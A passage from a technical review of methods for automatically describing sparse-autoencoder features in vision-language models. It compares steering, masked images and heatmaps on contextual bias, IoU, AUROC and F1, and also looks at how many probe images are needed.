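To measure this bias, the researchers took the 300 features with the largest difference in IoU between steering and top images. Gemma 3 sorted each description into "background", "animal" or "other". The table counts the features whose description was sorted into "background" for steering and "animal" for the other method. The last column is for a method that combines top images with steering.

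| Model | Marking | Top images | Top images with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Masks | 23 (7.7%) | 12 (4.0%) |
| Gemma 3 | Heatmaps | 125 (47.7%) | 116 (38.6%) |
| InternVL3 | Masks | 19 (6.3%) | 13 (4.3%) |
| InternVL3 | Heatmaps | 125 (41.7%) | 117 (39.0%) |

The count of 125 and the 47.7% reported for Gemma can't both be right. A count of 125 out of 300 is 41.7%, the same as for InternVL3, while 47.7% would require a count of 143. The paper's text repeats the 47.7%, so the count may be wrong. Either percentage is more than five times the one for masks.

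The error rate across all features is probably much lower than these percentages, because Ferrando and colleagues chose 300 features on which the methods disagreed strongly. The SAE on Gemma's middle layer has 7,690 features that are ever active, so if the 125 cases were the only ones, the rate would be 1.6%. It is unclear whether the researchers used the same 300 features for masks and heatmaps. If they chose them separately, the heatmap group would contain the features on which heatmap descriptions did especially badly.

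Steering's rate in the original table is 0% by construction, because the count includes only features that steering described as background and treats those descriptions as correct. Their high IoU is some evidence that they are right. But steering may be biased toward backgrounds, because it adds the direction at every position, and a texture or background can fill a whole photograph while an animal seldom does. Steering might therefore describe some animal features as backgrounds, and Ferrando and colleagues don't count those errors.

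The large difference between masks and heatmaps is still convincing because it has an obvious explanation. A heatmap leaves the bird in full view, so the VLM has to work out from the green that the bird is irrelevant, whereas a mask hides most of it. Masking doesn't prevent the error entirely, perhaps because some active patches include part of the animal or because the hidden area has a recognizable outline.

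### Steering and top images together

Ferrando and colleagues also combined the two methods by giving the VLM the same five marked images and adding the feature's direction to the encoder's activations while the encoder processed them. The marked images supply detail that a blank image lacks, and the added direction is meant to make the feature's concept stand out from the rest of each image.

| SAE | Description from | IoU | CLIP score | AUROC | Activation on generated images |
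|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, middle layer | Steering alone | .211 | .186 | .675 | .324 |
| Gemma 3, middle layer | Steering and masks | .216 | .193 | .788 | .461 |
| Gemma 3, middle layer | Steering and heatmaps | .203 | .189 | .838 | .505 |
| Gemma 3, later layer | Steering alone | .204 | .182 | .773 | 1.473 |
| Gemma 3, later layer | Steering and masks | .196 | .190 | .810 | 1.691 |
| Gemma 3, later layer | Steering and heatmaps | .183 | .186 | .908 | 2.156 |
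| InternVL3, middle layer | Steering alone | .220 | .191 | .655 | .141 |
| InternVL3, middle layer | Steering and masks | .228 | .199 | .823 | .254 |
| InternVL3, middle layer | Steering and heatmaps | .203 | .191 | .833 | .252 |

The improvement is largest on generated images. In Gemma's middle layer, steering raises the activation by about 40% over top images alone, whether the images are marked with masks or heatmaps. As in Lad and colleagues' test, a description that is too narrow could also score well.

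The combination has a lower IoU than steering alone for all three SAEs when it uses heatmaps, and in Gemma's later layer when it uses masks. These results don't quite support Ferrando and colleagues' own conclusion that the combination is the best method on every score, in both models and at both depths.

The combination does little to reduce contextual bias when the images have heatmaps. For Gemma, the count falls to 116 from either 125 or 143, a reduction of 7% or 19%. Replacing heatmaps with masks, without steering, reduces it by more than 80%, so how the images are marked affects this error far more than steering does.

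Masks with steering seem to be the best compromise for Gemma's middle layer. Their AUROC is practically the same as that of heatmaps without steering (.788 against .791), their activation on generated images is higher, and only 12 of the 300 selected features get a description that names an animal instead of a background. Choosing a method is harder for units outside a VLM, where steering is impossible. Masks work better when other objects in the images are misleading, and heatmaps work better when the unit depends on the surrounding scene, but a researcher usually doesn't know beforehand which is the case. It would be safer to get a description from each method and test both on new images than to rely on one.

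No single method was best for every feature. Ferrando and colleagues ranked the three descriptions of each Gemma feature on all their scores and kept the one with the best total rank. They most often kept the description that combined steering with top images, and they kept those from steering alone and top images alone about equally often. They then discarded features whose best description still scored poorly, which left about 5,000 of the 7,690.

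### Other evidence on heatmaps

*Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an informal test with the same outcome as the bias counts. The researchers gave a VLM an image and a copy overlaid with a heatmap, and the VLM misread the heatmap. Neither a longer explanation in the prompt nor leaving out the plain image solved the problem. When they replaced the heatmap with a mask, the VLM correctly named wood texture as the concept. They concluded that less relevant regions distract the VLM if they stay visible. They report that masks worked consistently on a range of concepts but give no counts.

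*A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses masked images rather than heatmaps in its pipeline for explaining a vision model's predictions, because a colour overlay lowers image quality and can hide important features of an object. This would be especially harmful for a unit that responds to a colour, since a green overlay changes the colour of the region the explainer has to describe.

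Ferrando and colleagues don't report scores for unmarked images, so their study can't show whether a heatmap is better than no marking. Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*. They studied dictionary features in the language model of LLaVA-MORE, a VLM built on Llama 3.1, and concentrated on features for spatial relations such as "on top of". GPT-4o-mini described each feature from up to five top samples, each an image and a question about it, with or without heatmaps on the images. It then tried to use the description to tell held-out samples that activate the feature from random ones. F1 was typically about 0.2 higher with heatmaps.

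That would be a large gain, but Naghashyar and colleagues call it an early result and don't say how many features it covers. Their heatmaps show the image regions used by the attention heads (components that move information between positions) that most influence the feature, rather than the feature's own activations. Such a map may be more helpful for a relation between two objects, but the result may not carry over to an ordinary activation heatmap.

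GPT-4o-mini also received the heatmaps when it judged the held-out samples, so part of the gain may come from easier judging rather than better descriptions. For example, a heatmap that covers a cup and the table under it makes it easier to decide that a sample fits "on top of", regardless of which images were used to write the description. To separate the two effects, one could write descriptions with and without heatmaps and judge all of them on plain images.

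Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) report the same gain in almost the same words in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*. Their description of the pipeline is also the same, so this is a single result published twice, not a replication.

The gain is consistent with the bias counts because the two comparisons use different baselines. A heatmap may well be better than a plain image, which doesn't show the explainer where the feature activates, and still lead to more contextual bias than a mask.

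### How many probe images are enough

Ferrando and colleagues also varied the size of the probe dataset from which they took the five top images. Larger datasets improved the descriptions on all four scores, but the gains became small beyond about 15,000 images. Adding steering improved the descriptions more than enlarging the dataset further, especially on the scores from generated images.

ImageNet's composition may explain why the gains level off at 15,000 images. If its 1,000 classes are equally common, that many images include about 15 of each class, enough to fill a set of five with a single class. A feature for something that appears in one in 20,000 photographs would need a much larger dataset. Such features may be too few to affect the average score, so we can't assume that 15,000 images are enough for every feature or every kind of image.

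A larger dataset also makes the top images more extreme, which isn't always an advantage. *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) tested how the choice of exemplars affects descriptions of dictionary features for synthetic faces, microscope images of tissue, and satellite images. GPT-4.1 wrote a description of each feature from activating and non-activating images, then used it to predict which held-out images activate the feature. The table gives the F1 score in percent for different numbers of exemplars.

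| Exemplars shown | Faces | Tissue | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.2 | 64.3 | 63.4 |
| 4 | 57.0 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| 8 | 59.3 | 67.9 | 68.7 |
| 24 | 60.9 | 68.1 | 69.7 |

Most of the gain comes from the first four to eight images, so using only five probably lowers the score by a few points at most. These features had one value per image and therefore no masks or heatmaps. If each image had a marked region, an explainer might need even fewer examples.

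Adding random non-activating images raised the scores by 0.6 to 3.9 points compared with using none. Adding ones chosen to resemble the activating images without the concept lowered the scores by 2.3 to 5.6 points. Meissen and colleagues suggest that real photographs differing only in the concept are rare. The drop in scores is evidence against the kind of partner images that Bouanani and colleagues use, although the two studies select them differently.

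Using only the most strongly activating images scored lower than randomly sampling from a wider range of activations, both on the tissue images (63.6% versus 69.9%) and on the satellite images (65.0% versus 71.2%). On the synthetic faces, the difference was only about one point. Meissen and colleagues explain that the strongest activations in real data often come from outliers. For example, one tissue feature responds to unusually pale staining, and the images that activate it most may be empty slides with no tissue.
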